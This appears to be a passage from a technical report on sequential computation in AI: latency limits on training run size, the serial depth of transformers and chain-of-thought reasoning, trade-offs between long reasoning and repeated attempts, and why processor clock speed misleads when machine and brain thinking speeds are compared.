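Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derive their limit of about 10³¹ FLOP for a three-month run by applying the span law to training. They model a network as a stack of 100 blocks, each with two matrix multiplications in sequence. The forward and backward passes together take 400 multiplications in a row. Each multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, which is the A100's 4.5-microsecond minimum plus an allowance for communication between chips. A step therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so a three-month run can have at most about 2.2 billion steps.

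With 4 million tokens per batch, those steps process about 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens. Under the common rule that a model makes the best use of compute when it trains on about 20 tokens per parameter, this is enough for a model with about 4 × 10¹⁴ parameters. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the run uses about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. In general,

largest run ≈ 0.3 × (bT / 4kτ)² FLOP

where b is the batch size in tokens, T the length of the run, k the number of blocks and τ the minimum time per multiplication. The part in brackets is the number of tokens processed, and 0.3 is 6 divided by 20. The square appears because a run with time for twice as many tokens can also train a model twice as large. Halving the latency, halving the number of blocks or doubling the batch would therefore raise the limit fourfold, as would allowing six months instead of three. It also makes the estimate sensitive to errors, and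 Erdil and Schneider-Joseph regard their latency figures as reliable only to within one or two orders of magnitude.

The 2 × 10³¹ FLOP barrier limits how much compute a three-month run can use effectively. A developer could exceed it by using very large batches, but beyond the critical batch size most of the extra compute would be wasted.

Chips become less efficient well before this point. When more chips share a matrix multiplication, each gets smaller pieces, and the arithmetic in a piece shrinks faster than the data the chip must move. Multiplying two square matrices of side n takes n³ multiplications but involves only 3n² numbers. For 8-bit numbers, an H100 needs matrices of about 900 by 900 before arithmetic, rather than memory, limits its speed. Connections between servers are slower still. In simulations of three-month runs, utilisation on H100s fell below 80% of what a single chip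 can sustain when runs reached about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. On the older A100, this happened at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because an H100 server does about three times as much arithmetic as an A100 server but has only twice the network bandwidth.

Past that threshold, adding chips still makes a run faster, but less than proportionally, until the run reaches the latency barrier and more chips give no further speedup. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also simulated several changes that would keep utilisation high in larger runs.

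| H100 system, standard (dense) model | Run size at which utilisation falls (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All latencies ten times lower | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| All chips linked as fast as those within one server | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both hardware changes | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Baseline hardware, much faster batch growth | 3 × 10³³ |

Faster batch growth helps most but is also the most uncertain assumption. The baseline assumes the critical batch size grows as the sixth root of compute, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derived from a theoretical argument about the loss. They also expect the number of layers to grow at about the same rate, so the two nearly cancel. The last row instead uses DeepSeek's estimate that the critical batch size grows at close to the cube root of compute. This raises the latency barrier to about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, and a run of that size would use more energy than the world produces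 in a year.

The measurements from 2025 fall between these assumptions. If the critical batch size grows as the square root of the data, and data grows as the square root of compute, the batch grows as the fourth root of compute. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's general formula then puts the barrier at about 5 × 10³³ FLOP. This is a very long extrapolation, because a run of that size would use about a million times as much data as the roughly 10¹¹ tokens on which Bergsma and colleagues trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model. If the batch instead stopped growing at the 17 million tokens that Merrill and colleagues measured, and models kept 100 blocks, the barrier would be about 4 × 10³² FLOP. Either way, the original estimate of 10³¹ FLOP looks somewhat too low.

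Known training runs are far smaller. In 2024 Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the largest at about 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI later estimated about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025. Developers rarely publish these figures. If the fivefold annual growth described above has continued, the largest runs in late 2026 use a few times 10²⁷ FLOP. At that rate, they would pass 10²⁸ within about a year and reach 2 × 10³¹ in five or six years.

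Cost may limit that growth first. At 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars. In 2024, a single matrix multiplication in a large training run typically took 1 to 10 milliseconds, at least a hundred times the 9-microsecond minimum, so latency was not yet limiting training. Latency becomes a limit sooner when a trained model answers a question.

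## Sequential steps when a trained model answers

Almost all current language models are transformers, in which each layer combines information about a token with information about the tokens before it. Each layer can process a whole prompt at once, but the model generates its answer one token at a time. The number of layers is the same for easy and hard questions, so the number of operations that must run one after another to produce a single token is nearly fixed.

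Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated upper bounds on this length for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. They counted operations on at most two numbers at a time, as in the example of adding a list in pairs. For the 27-billion-parameter version, the bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in view, or 11,662 for the longest text the model accepts. The bound for the 1-billion-parameter version is 4,490, so the larger model's bound is only 2.6 times as high, though it has 27 times as many parameters.

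Information from the last layer can return to the first only through a generated token. If the 27-billion-parameter model generates 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, the chain of dependent operations can therefore grow to roughly 117 million. Researchers call this reasoning text a chain of thought, and they call models trained to produce long chains of thought reasoning models.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

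depth per token ≈ layers × (4 log₂ width + log₂ context + 17)

Width is how many numbers represent each token inside the model, and context is the number of tokens the model can draw on. A model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 8,600 sequential steps. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, while doubling the width adds less than 5%. None of the open-weight reasoning models that Sheffield and colleagues examined had a depth above 17,000, and depth had grown slowly over several years. Developers have mostly added serial computation by having models write out longer reasoning.

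They could also run the same layers several times for each token, or feed the model's internal state back into the first layer without turning it into text. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, repeats layers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think this could still be two or three times the depth of OpenAI's models just before Astra. But a few hundred tokens of written reasoning can add far more depth than that.

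### What extra tokens let a transformer compute

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out which problems a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve in principle, depending on how many tokens it may generate before answering. The input length n can be arbitrarily large.

| Tokens before the answer | What the transformer can solve | Example |
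|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems within reach of a circuit of constant depth | Cannot simulate every finite-state machine (a device that reads symbols in order and updates one of a fixed set of states) |
| About log n | At most slightly more | Still cannot tell whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets |
| Proportional to n | Every finite-state machine, among other things | Can track five cups through n shuffles |
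| Up to some fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time | Can solve systems of linear equations |

Extra tokens help with tasks such as tracking shuffled cups. Someone shuffles five cups n times, and the model has to give their final order. Complexity theorists widely conjecture that no constant-depth circuit can do this for every n. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), a number of tokens proportional to n is enough, because the model can write down the order after each shuffle and then only has to work out the next one.

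Merrill and Sabharwal's proof generalises this. Each token records one step of a simple computer, and the transformer reads earlier tokens to recover what that computer had stored, so it can reproduce t steps with t tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of tokens helps.

The proofs assume idealised attention (the mechanism by which a transformer uses information from earlier tokens), and the negative results depend on unproven conjectures. The positive results show that suitable parameters exist, but training might not find them. The theorems also do not specify the input length at which a real network with a hundred layers fails, and many practical questions may be short enough for it to answer directly.

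### Problems that resist parallel computation

The cups problem needs more than constant depth, but a depth of about log₂ n is enough, because two shuffles in a row amount to one combined shuffle and a computer can merge all n of them in pairs. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that many important problems have no such shortcut. They call a problem inherently serial if no circuit of manageable size can solve it with a depth that grows only as a power of log n. They hypothesise that progress in reasoning, decision making and modelling physical systems requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation.

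Sudoku illustrates how problems differ in their need for sequential steps. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill many blanks independently, while in a hard one each blank depends on others. A collection of easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones. Rule 110 is a more formal example. It updates a row of cells using eight fixed rules, and each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Yet predicting a distant row is as hard to parallelise as any problem solvable in polynomial time, so most theorists think a computer must work through the rows in between.

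Liu and colleagues also cite experiments in which a simulated humanoid learned to move. A network with 8 layers and a width of 256 outperformed one with 4 layers and a width of 4,096.

They acknowledge that their theory concerns the hardest cases. A parallel method might solve most practical instances, or give an approximate answer that is good enough. This weakens their claim about mathematical questions in particular. They compare a school maths problem to a network of arithmetic operations, and evaluating an arbitrarily large network is inherently serial under standard assumptions. But a typical school problem has only a few operations in sequence, and a modern model may have enough layers to do them all before it produces its first token.

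The LessWrong post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports what recent models can do without written reasoning. Astra answered 77% of a set of competition maths questions correctly, compared with 39% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5. On a task requiring up to ten consecutive lookups, accuracy rose from 63% to 100%. Sudoku scores rose only from 25% to 31%, and scores on KenKen, a similar puzzle with arithmetic constraints, from 3% to 15%. The weak puzzle scores fit the serial hypothesis, although a difference between two models can have many causes.

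The same post tested whether extra parallel computation helps by adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each prompt. The model reads a prompt in parallel, so these tokens allow more computation without lengthening the chain. Astra's score rose by about 12 percentage points on competition maths and by about 4 points, from 20%, on predicting hash values (scrambled codes calculated from an input). Some of the benefit of a longer text may therefore come from additional parallel computation.

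### One long chain or many short attempts

A developer can run many short attempts at once and choose an answer from them, instead of generating one long chain. This takes little more time than a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 1%, this probability is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300.

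Finding the correct answer requires a reliable checker, such as a set of software tests or a program that verifies proofs. A majority vote doesn't help in this example if some wrong answer appears in 2% of attempts, because more attempts only make that answer more certain to win. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studied the choice between more training and more attempts in a simplified mathematical model. More attempts were the better choice when the scoring system was accurate and the task easy enough, but their advantage shrank as the task became harder.

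Short attempts are almost useless on some tasks. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of connections between points and asked which of two destinations a starting point was linked to. In one version, the connections form two separate paths, and the solver looks up one point's neighbours at a time. When each path has length 100, 99 lookups always give the right answer, but 49 or fewer give exactly a 50% chance, and a vote among such attempts does no better.

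A second version adds junctions where the solver can take either a short or a long route. If the solver makes somewhat too few lookups, the number of attempts needed for a reliable vote grows exponentially with the number of junctions. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested this on small transformers they trained for the task, using a checker, and on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from DeepSeek R1, using a vote. In both cases, they found a range in which shortening the chain slightly required many more attempts. However, they designed these graphs to be difficult, and ordinary questions may have easier structures.

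On mathematics, the evidence mostly favours longer chains, but less strongly. In *L1* (2025), Aggarwal and Welleck trained models to keep their reasoning to a requested length. For the same total number of tokens, voting was almost always worse than a longer chain. Voting still improved reasoning models' results, in some cases by more than 10%, so a developer with enough computing power can use both. Liu and colleagues describe a similar result on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy kept rising with longer reasoning until the model ran out of context, while the benefit of voting levelled off.

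*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) looked at tasks that require many correct steps in a row. At each turn, Gemma 3 generated enough short answers to use as many tokens as a chain of thought. Voting among these answers helped only slightly, and the results were worse than those of a larger model that used no written reasoning. The paper contrasts this with earlier work by Snell and colleagues, in which voting was highly competitive on maths and common-sense questions. The results may differ from those in *L1* because of the models used, since training a model specifically to reason at length makes a long chain more useful.

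A long chain takes a little more compute than many short attempts with the same total number of tokens, because the model attends to all earlier tokens in an attempt when it generates each new one. The comparisons above therefore slightly overstate the advantage of long chains. Many short attempts are still attractive when a reliable checker is available, when each attempt is long enough to solve the problem, or when the user cannot wait.

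### Exchanging training for computation at use

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, made the earliest careful measurement of this exchange, using Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 neural networks through self-play on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Before each move, the program searches a tree of possible continuations, and a larger tree takes more compute.

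On the 9 × 9 board, Jones varied the search tree from 1 to 512 positions. Programs trained with ten times the compute needed only about one-fifteenth as much compute during play to reach the same strength. Ten times the search reduced the training compute needed by a factor of about seven. If this rate held across the whole range, going from 1 position to 512 would have the same effect as using about 200 times the training compute. Jones had thought of play as needing much less compute than training, and he was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. He reasoned that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. The largest training runs used only about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the best programs already play Hex perfectly on such a small board, so they cannot improve further.

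*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), which considers whether cheap models will catch up with expensive ones, uses a simpler rule that it attributes to Villalobos and Atkinson (2023): doubling the training compute and halving the compute used to run the model leaves performance unchanged. The rule is convenient for forecasting, but even the trade-off in Jones' game did not match it exactly.

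In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked how to train a language model whose user will make repeated attempts. To the usual scaling law they added a fourth term that falls as the number of attempts rises, and they fitted the extended law to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. The models answered questions from eight sets, which covered subjects including simple science, arithmetic and spatial reasoning.

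A smaller model uses less compute per attempt, so the same compute budget allows more attempts. A budget of 140 billion FLOP per token allows one attempt by a model with 70 billion parameters or 70 attempts by a model with 1 billion. Roberts and colleagues found no single exchange rate between model size and number of attempts, but the best choice was consistently a much smaller model trained on far more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. Models they trained this way did better than conventionally trained ones, and the advantage remained after further training on example answers. They counted a question as solved if any attempt was correct, which leaves out the difficulty of picking the right one. All their models were far smaller than commercial systems.

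Their result also affects the latency barrier for training, which limits how many tokens a run can process. If a model is trained on 200 tokens per parameter instead of 20, with the same batch size, the largest three-month run in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's calculation shrinks tenfold, to about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

### How much training compute reasoning replaced

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, estimated how many times more training compute the older type of model would have needed to match the first reasoning models, a factor called the compute-equivalent gain. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating training compute to benchmark score for OpenAI's GPT models, then read off the compute at which the curve reached the score of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. They divided this by the training compute of GPT-4o, on which o1 was probably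 based, and got a gain of about 9 on the GPQA Diamond benchmark.

They repeated the calculation with difficult problems from MATH, a set of school competition questions, and with a practice version of the AIME, an American mathematics contest. They also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model was mainly the older one with added reasoning training. Across these comparisons, the gain was between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more compute to train.

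Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended reasoning, so Ho and Berg could attribute about half of the gain to the additional training and half to the longer reasoning. Because gains multiply, half of a tenfold gain is a factor of about 3. Extended reasoning increased the number of output tokens 10 to 20 times, which suggests that this increase replaced roughly 3 times the training compute. That is a worse rate than in Hex, but the estimate is based on one model and on a total gain that is itself very uncertain.

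Ho and Berg had few data points, and some of the questions may have appeared in the training data. They also had to guess which older model each reasoning model was built on. OpenAI may have built o3, for example, on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. The fitted curve ignores other improvements in training methods, which could make the gain from reasoning look too small. Near the top of an S-shaped curve, a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in compute. The largest estimates imply training runs that would need more text than exists.

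The gain also depends on the task. With its largest reasoning budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on the practice AIME as on GPQA Diamond. About 10% of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning made little difference to creative writing or to guessing where a photograph was taken. Reasoning training works best on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and most benchmarks are of this kind, so a tenfold gain may be too high an estimate for much ordinary work.

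### Counting steps in a forecast

A model can score higher by taking more steps, so the score alone does not show whether the underlying method improved. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks depended on models that cost more to run, even as the price of reaching any given score fell quickly. A useful report of a result gives the number of tokens in the longest chain, the number of attempts, how the final answer was chosen, and the cost. Testing models without written reasoning, as in the Astra comparison, is one way to hold the number of sequential tokens constant.

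The compute needed for each answer also determines when a new capability becomes widely useful. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters trains on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and its developer can get the same improvement by tripling the training compute or by lengthening each answer from 500 tokens to 7,500. If the extra training compute goes equally into a larger model and more data, longer answers use less compute in total until the model has given about 1.3 billion of them, after which the larger training run would have used less. Longer reasoning can thus bring forward the first demonstration of a capability by more than it brings forward cheap, widespread use.

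Some capabilities may also be too slow to be practical, whatever the budget. A task that needs 10 million tokens in sequence takes more than two days at 50 tokens per second and just under three hours at 1,000.

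## Why clock speed misleads when brains and chips are compared

A neuron signals to others with brief electrical pulses called spikes, at a peak rate of about 200 per second. A modern processor runs at about two billion clock cycles per second. That is ten million times as many, but it does not follow that a machine able to think like a person would do so ten million times faster. Erdil wrote *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* because he often saw people infer speedups this way. In the discussion below the essay, he recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, used the comparison in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Two well-known published versions of the comparison infer a smaller speedup.

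The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the figures of 200 spikes and two billion cycles per second in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reproduced on AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. He calls neurons "a full seven orders of magnitude slower than a modern microprocessor" and infers that the brain is "incapable of rapidly performing any computation that requires a large number of sequential operations". He expects many cognitive tasks to become far more efficient once fast sequential processing complements the brain's parallel pattern matching. He does not claim in the passage that a machine would think ten million times faster.

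Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come closer to that claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare transistors, which switch billions of times per second, with fast neurons, which fire a hundred times per second. They allow a thousand sequential transistor operations for the work of each spike, and hundreds of transistors may work in parallel at each step. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book, they conclude that "AIs could still think 10,000 times faster than a human". The allowance covers transmitting a spike but not the neuron's "decision" to fire, though they would be surprised if that decision required well over a thousand more sequential steps. They offer the 10,000-fold figure as a lower bound on what physics permits, not as a forecast for any particular AI system.

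The inputs to the speed ratio are rough. The neurobiologist Liqun Luo, in *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (Nautilus, 2018), compares a neuron's maximum of 1,000 spikes per second with a personal computer's ten billion additions per second, which again gives a ratio of ten million. Erdil uses typical firing rates of 1 to 100 spikes per second. With a two-gigahertz clock, firing rates between 1 and 1,000 per second give ratios from two million to two billion.

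A more serious problem is that the ratio compares only the time per step. If the longest chain of dependent steps sets the running time, then

speedup = (brain's steps × time per brain step) / (machine's steps × time per machine step)

The ratio of a chip's hardware speed to a brain's equals the speedup in thinking only if both need the same number of steps and the chip completes one step per cycle. A processor can therefore have a much higher limit on sequential operations per second than a brain without finishing a thought faster by the same factor.

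### Different amounts of work per tick

A neuron's spike and a chip's clock cycle do different work. According to Luo, a typical mammalian neuron receives signals from about 1,000 others and sends signals to about 1,000. The brain has roughly 100 trillion of these connections, called synapses, all working in parallel. A chip has far fewer arithmetic units and reuses them for different parts of a calculation.

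An H100 doing one multiplication and one addition for every synapse in the brain would need 370 million cycles, or 0.2 seconds, at its peak of about 541,000 FLOP per cycle. If each synapse's strength took up one byte, reading the strengths from memory would take 30 seconds, and they would not fit on one chip anyway. The brain's synapses can all respond within a few milliseconds, so the chip would take longer to go through the whole network once, even though its clock is millions of times faster than a neuron.

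Most neurons are silent at any given moment, so a program could in principle skip most of this arithmetic. However, in the discussion under Erdil's essay, the chip engineer who proposed a separate multiplying unit for every weight points out that GPUs gain speed from skipping only when the skipped operations follow a regular pattern. Connections in the brain are highly irregular. He thinks future chips could run perhaps a hundred times faster by handling irregular patterns.

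In writing, the extra steps use up most of the chip's advantage in clock speed. A fast typist produces about one word per second, and a neuron firing at its peak rate spikes 200 times in that second. Erdil calculated that a language model on an A100 is limited to 50 tokens per second, or about 20 words per second by his conversion. At that speed, each word takes 70 million clock cycles. The A100's clock runs seven million times as fast as the neuron, but the model uses about 350,000 times as many cycles per word as the typist has spike intervals, so it writes only about 20 times as fast.

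Fast cycles are still useful. As another commenter noted, they let a machine match a person even when its method needs many more steps, just as a fast computer can make up for a poor sorting algorithm on a short list. But the machine may not produce an answer any sooner than the person.

### The hundred-step rule

Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out in 1982 how few steps the brain can take in sequence. *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (Feldman, Fanty and colleagues, 1987) explains the resulting hundred-step rule with simple tasks. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. Neurons take a few milliseconds to respond, so the brain has time for only about a hundred neural steps in sequence. The best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for less general versions of these tasks.

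Feldman and colleagues used the rule to argue that the brain must do much of its work in parallel, but they also pointed out that parallelism has limits. Each retina has more than a million cells, so a separate neuron for every pair of points would require about 500 billion neurons, several times more than the whole brain contains. The brain's method must therefore limit the number of neurons it uses as well as the number of steps.

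If recognition really takes only a hundred sequential steps, the clock argument has a firmer basis, because a machine with enough parallel units could copy the brain's method. If each neural step takes a thousand clock cycles, as Yudkowsky and Soares allow, a one-gigahertz machine would finish in a tenth of a millisecond, 5,000 times faster than a person. But the machine would also need the brain's parallelism. Feldman and colleagues thought that wiring would be the main obstacle, because each neuron connects to thousands of others, while a circuit on a conventional chip of the 1980s rarely sent its output to more than six.

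The number of steps also depends on what counts as one. In his lecture notes, the philosopher Ron Mallon gives the example of printing a document. Clicking "print" is a single step for the user, but the computer has to print every letter. A language model with 100 layers does about 200 matrix multiplications in sequence for each token, which is close to the brain's hundred steps. If each addition of two numbers counts separately, the sequence is far longer, up to 11,662 operations for the largest version of Gemma 3. Similarly, a neuron combining 1,000 inputs takes one step under the rule, but adding them in pairs takes ten additions in a row.

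Fodor and Pylyshyn made a broader objection in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), their critique of neural-network theories of the mind. They argued that absolute speed depends on how hardware carries out a method and reveals little about the method itself. They were also not certain that spikes are always the relevant events, especially in learning and memory. Chemical processes in dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives signals, run on many time scales. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the hundred-step rule "excludes nothing".

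That claim is too strong for quick recognition, since signals still have to pass from neuron to neuron between the eye and a spoken answer, and each stage takes time. But the rule limits the number of stages, not the number of operations within them. Luo also notes that events within dendrites can be faster than the millisecond a signal takes to cross a synapse. If much of the brain's computation happens there, the firing rate is a poor measure of the brain's time per operation, and the clock comparison lacks a sound figure for the brain too.

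### Erdil's case for throughput

Erdil prefers to compare how much computation brains and machines do per second. He puts the brain at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, with a wide margin of error. This is close to the peak of an H100, which uses 700 watts compared with the brain's 20. Language models in 2024 needed between 10¹¹ and 10¹² FLOP per token, so hardware with the brain's capacity could generate 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. On this basis, he did not think the models of the time were faster thinkers than people in any meaningful sense, although they could handle far more work in parallel.

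The measure also applies to whole populations. Eight billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each total 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, roughly the peak of eight billion H100s. Erdil would accept that AI systems' thinking had become faster than humanity's in an important sense if the world's AI systems together did orders of magnitude more arithmetic than that.

One commenter objected that FLOP/s means different things for chips and brains. It measures how fast a chip delivers results that a user can check, but for a brain it is an estimate of internal activity, and a better method might produce the same behaviour with much less arithmetic. Erdil replied that the abilities of neural networks depend closely on the compute used to train and run them. He added that a future model might do the work of GPT-4 with a tenth of the compute, but the amount GPT-4 currently uses would still matter.

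Throughput also has a weakness, because it doesn't measure how fast sequential steps can be done. A billion people can do a billion times as much work as one person, but they can't finish a long chain of reasoning a billion times sooner. Another commenter argued that sequential speed is what would speed up history, since researchers who think 10 to 100 times faster could do decades of work in a year. If that work consists of long chains of dependent ideas, a forecast based only on total FLOP/s would miss this effect.

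### Building a faster brain

Several of Erdil's critics thought the clock comparison was still informative about future hardware. One pointed out that running a fixed circuit's clock a thousand times slower makes every computation take a thousand times as long. But a brain and a chip are different circuits, and the critic accepted that even two chips cannot be compared directly by clock speed.

He compared how much power a processor and the brain use per unit of volume. A desktop processor gives off about 100 watts per square centimetre. If it is a millimetre thick, that makes 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre, compared with about 0.01 for the brain. He inferred that once engineers can run the brain's computations on silicon, they can run them at far higher power and therefore much faster. But some of this 100,000-fold difference is waste. By Erdil's figures, an H100 uses 35 times as much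 power as the brain for the same amount of arithmetic. A less efficient machine can therefore have a higher power density without being faster.

The chip engineer considered a person who reacts to something in 300 milliseconds. About 100 of those milliseconds go to signals travelling through the nerves, which leaves time for roughly 190 layers of neurons at a millisecond each. He assumed that a machine with a multiplying unit for every connection could finish each layer in ten clock cycles. If signals crossed the machine almost instantly, it would need a clock of about 6 GHz to react a million times faster than the person. At the H100's 1.83 GHz, it would react nearly 300,000 times faster.

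Signals do travel much faster in machines. PsyPost's *It feels instantaneous, but how long does it really take to think* reports that the fastest nerve fibres between the spinal cord and the muscles carry signals at 70 to 120 metres per second, whereas light travels at 300 million metres per second. Bostrom calculated that if a signal had to cross a system and return within 10 milliseconds, a brain could fill about 0.11 cubic metres, while an electronic system could be the size of a dwarf planet.

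The engineer's machine would still be large enough for signal delays to matter, as Erdil objected. By a rough calculation, a model with 175 billion weights would need the silicon of about 650,000 H100s, which would cover 650 square metres. If the model has 100 layers and the chips lie flat, each layer covers a square about 2.5 metres across, which light takes 8.5 nanoseconds to cross. Ten cycles at 1.83 GHz add about 5.5 nanoseconds, so each layer takes about 14 nanoseconds. The engineer allows a millisecond for a layer of neurons, so the machine would be roughly 70,000 times faster. With as many weights as the brain has synapses, the light delay grows to about 200 nanoseconds and the speedup falls to around 5,000 times.

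Stacking the chips would shorten these distances, while slower signals and extra operations in each layer would reduce the speedup. The calculation supports Yudkowsky and Soares on one point, that physics allows a brain-sized network to run thousands of times faster than a brain. But the machine would need the silicon of several hundred million H100s, and somebody would first have to find weights that make it think well. The engineer did not expect anyone to build such a machine soon, because slower systems that share their hardware get far more value from the same silicon. The Taalas chip, which has its weights built in, takes about 59 microseconds per token for a small model, whereas his imagined machine would run through 190 layers in about one microsecond.

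### Speed on whole tasks

Developers can always make a model faster by accepting worse answers, for example by giving it fewer layers. GPT-3.5 produced tokens faster than its successor, GPT-4, but was less capable. Erdil thinks it fair to say that GPT-4 still "thinks faster" on a difficult problem.

One way to avoid this problem is to compare speeds only on tasks that both people and machines can do. A commenter who proposed this comparison in 2024 estimated that language models were 10 to 100 times faster than people on such tasks. The ratios below cover a much wider range. The writing figures use Erdil's conversion of 50 tokens to 20 words, and the reading, multiplication and programming figures are rough calculations.

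| Task | Person | Machine | Machine's speed relative to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two ten-digit numbers | 100 s by hand | 2 ns on a processor | 50 billion |
| Read text | 4 words/s | 40,000 words/s (Llama 4 Maverick, 2025) | 10,000 |
| Write text | 1 word/s | 20 words/s (Erdil's limit, 2024) | 20 |
| Write text | 1 word/s | 400 words/s (Llama 4 Maverick, 2025) | 400 |
| Write text | 1 word/s | 6,800 words/s (Taalas' chip with a small model, 2026) | 6,800 |
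| Change and test a program | 4 hours | 12 minutes at 1,000 tokens/s | 20 |
| Play top-level chess on a 1997 home computer | Normal playing time | Orders of magnitude longer | Far below 1 |

Clock speed explains very little of this variation. The 2025 figures for Maverick come from a server with eight B200s, whose clocks run only about 1.3 times as fast as the A100's. The server writes 20 times as fast as Erdil's limit because of the extra memory bandwidth, small batches and drafted tokens described earlier. Maverick reads much faster than it writes because it can process a whole prompt in parallel. Running at a fifth of their peak rate, the eight chips could read about 100,000 tokens per second.

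Even on a single problem, the ratio of machine speed to human speed can vary enormously with the method. A processor multiplies two ten-digit numbers in a few cycles. A language model that writes out 200 tokens of working at 1,000 tokens per second takes a fifth of a second, which is only 500 times faster than a person with pen and paper.

One commenter claimed that whenever AI has managed a task, it has done it far faster than people. Erdil offered the chess programs of 1997 as a counterexample. IBM's Deep Blue was about as strong as the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it ran on a supercomputer. Programs on home computers were clearly weaker, and Erdil argued that they could have matched top players if given orders of magnitude more time than their opponents. Another commenter doubted this, because a home computer of the time might have had only 16 megabytes of memory and could have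 run out long before the extra time helped.

Erdil also thought the commenter's claim was close to a tautology, since people tend not to say a machine can do a task until it does it well in a reasonable time. He accepted a weaker version, that the compute a program needs to match the best people can fall so quickly that the program soon goes from much slower than they are to much faster. If so, an estimate of when a machine can first do a task at any speed is also a rough estimate of when it will do that task quickly. The time between the two depends on how fast algorithms and hardware improve.

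Programming is harder to compare, because counting lines of code ignores whether the code works. One commenter estimated that 50 tokens per second amounts to 18,000 lines of code per hour, at least 100 times what an average developer writes. At 1,000 tokens per second, the ratio would be at least 2,000. Suppose a change to a program takes a developer four hours, while an AI system needs to generate 100,000 tokens in sequence and wait ten minutes for tests. At 50 tokens per second, the system finishes in 43 minutes, about six times faster than the developer. At 1,000, it finishes in under 12 minutes, about 20 times faster. Even if it generated tokens instantly, it would be only 24 times faster, because the tests would still take ten minutes.

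Physical work imposes a stricter limit. The chip engineer imagined an AI system that does ten years of engine design in a day. A factory then spends a month making a thousand candidate engines in parallel, and testing them takes another month. Ten rounds take about 20 months, compared with a century for human engineers. The design work is more than 3,600 times faster, but the whole project is only about 60 times faster.

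## Measuring algorithmic progress in solvers, chess and image recognition

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed capability. Researchers usually express it as a compute-equivalent gain, the measure Ho and Berg used for reasoning models. If a new method with compute C/f matches an old method with compute C, the gain is f. An image classifier that reaches the old accuracy with a tenth of the training compute has a gain of 10. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats f as a function of C, because some improvements to language models reduce compute by a larger factor at larger scales. For those improvements, a single value of f holds only for the amount of compute at which it was measured.

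A tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency means that a new method needs a tenth of the compute to match the old method's result. If it uses the same compute instead, it gets the result the old method would have reached with ten times as much. Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, that improvement in the result is small for a language model, so a gain that is large when measured in compute can look small when measured in performance.

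Some studies report a yearly factor and others a halving time, the number of months in which the compute needed falls by half. For a halving time of h months,

yearly factor = 2^(12/h)

A halving time of eight months corresponds to a yearly gain of about 2.8 times (2^1.5), and a threefold yearly gain corresponds to a halving time of 7.6 months.

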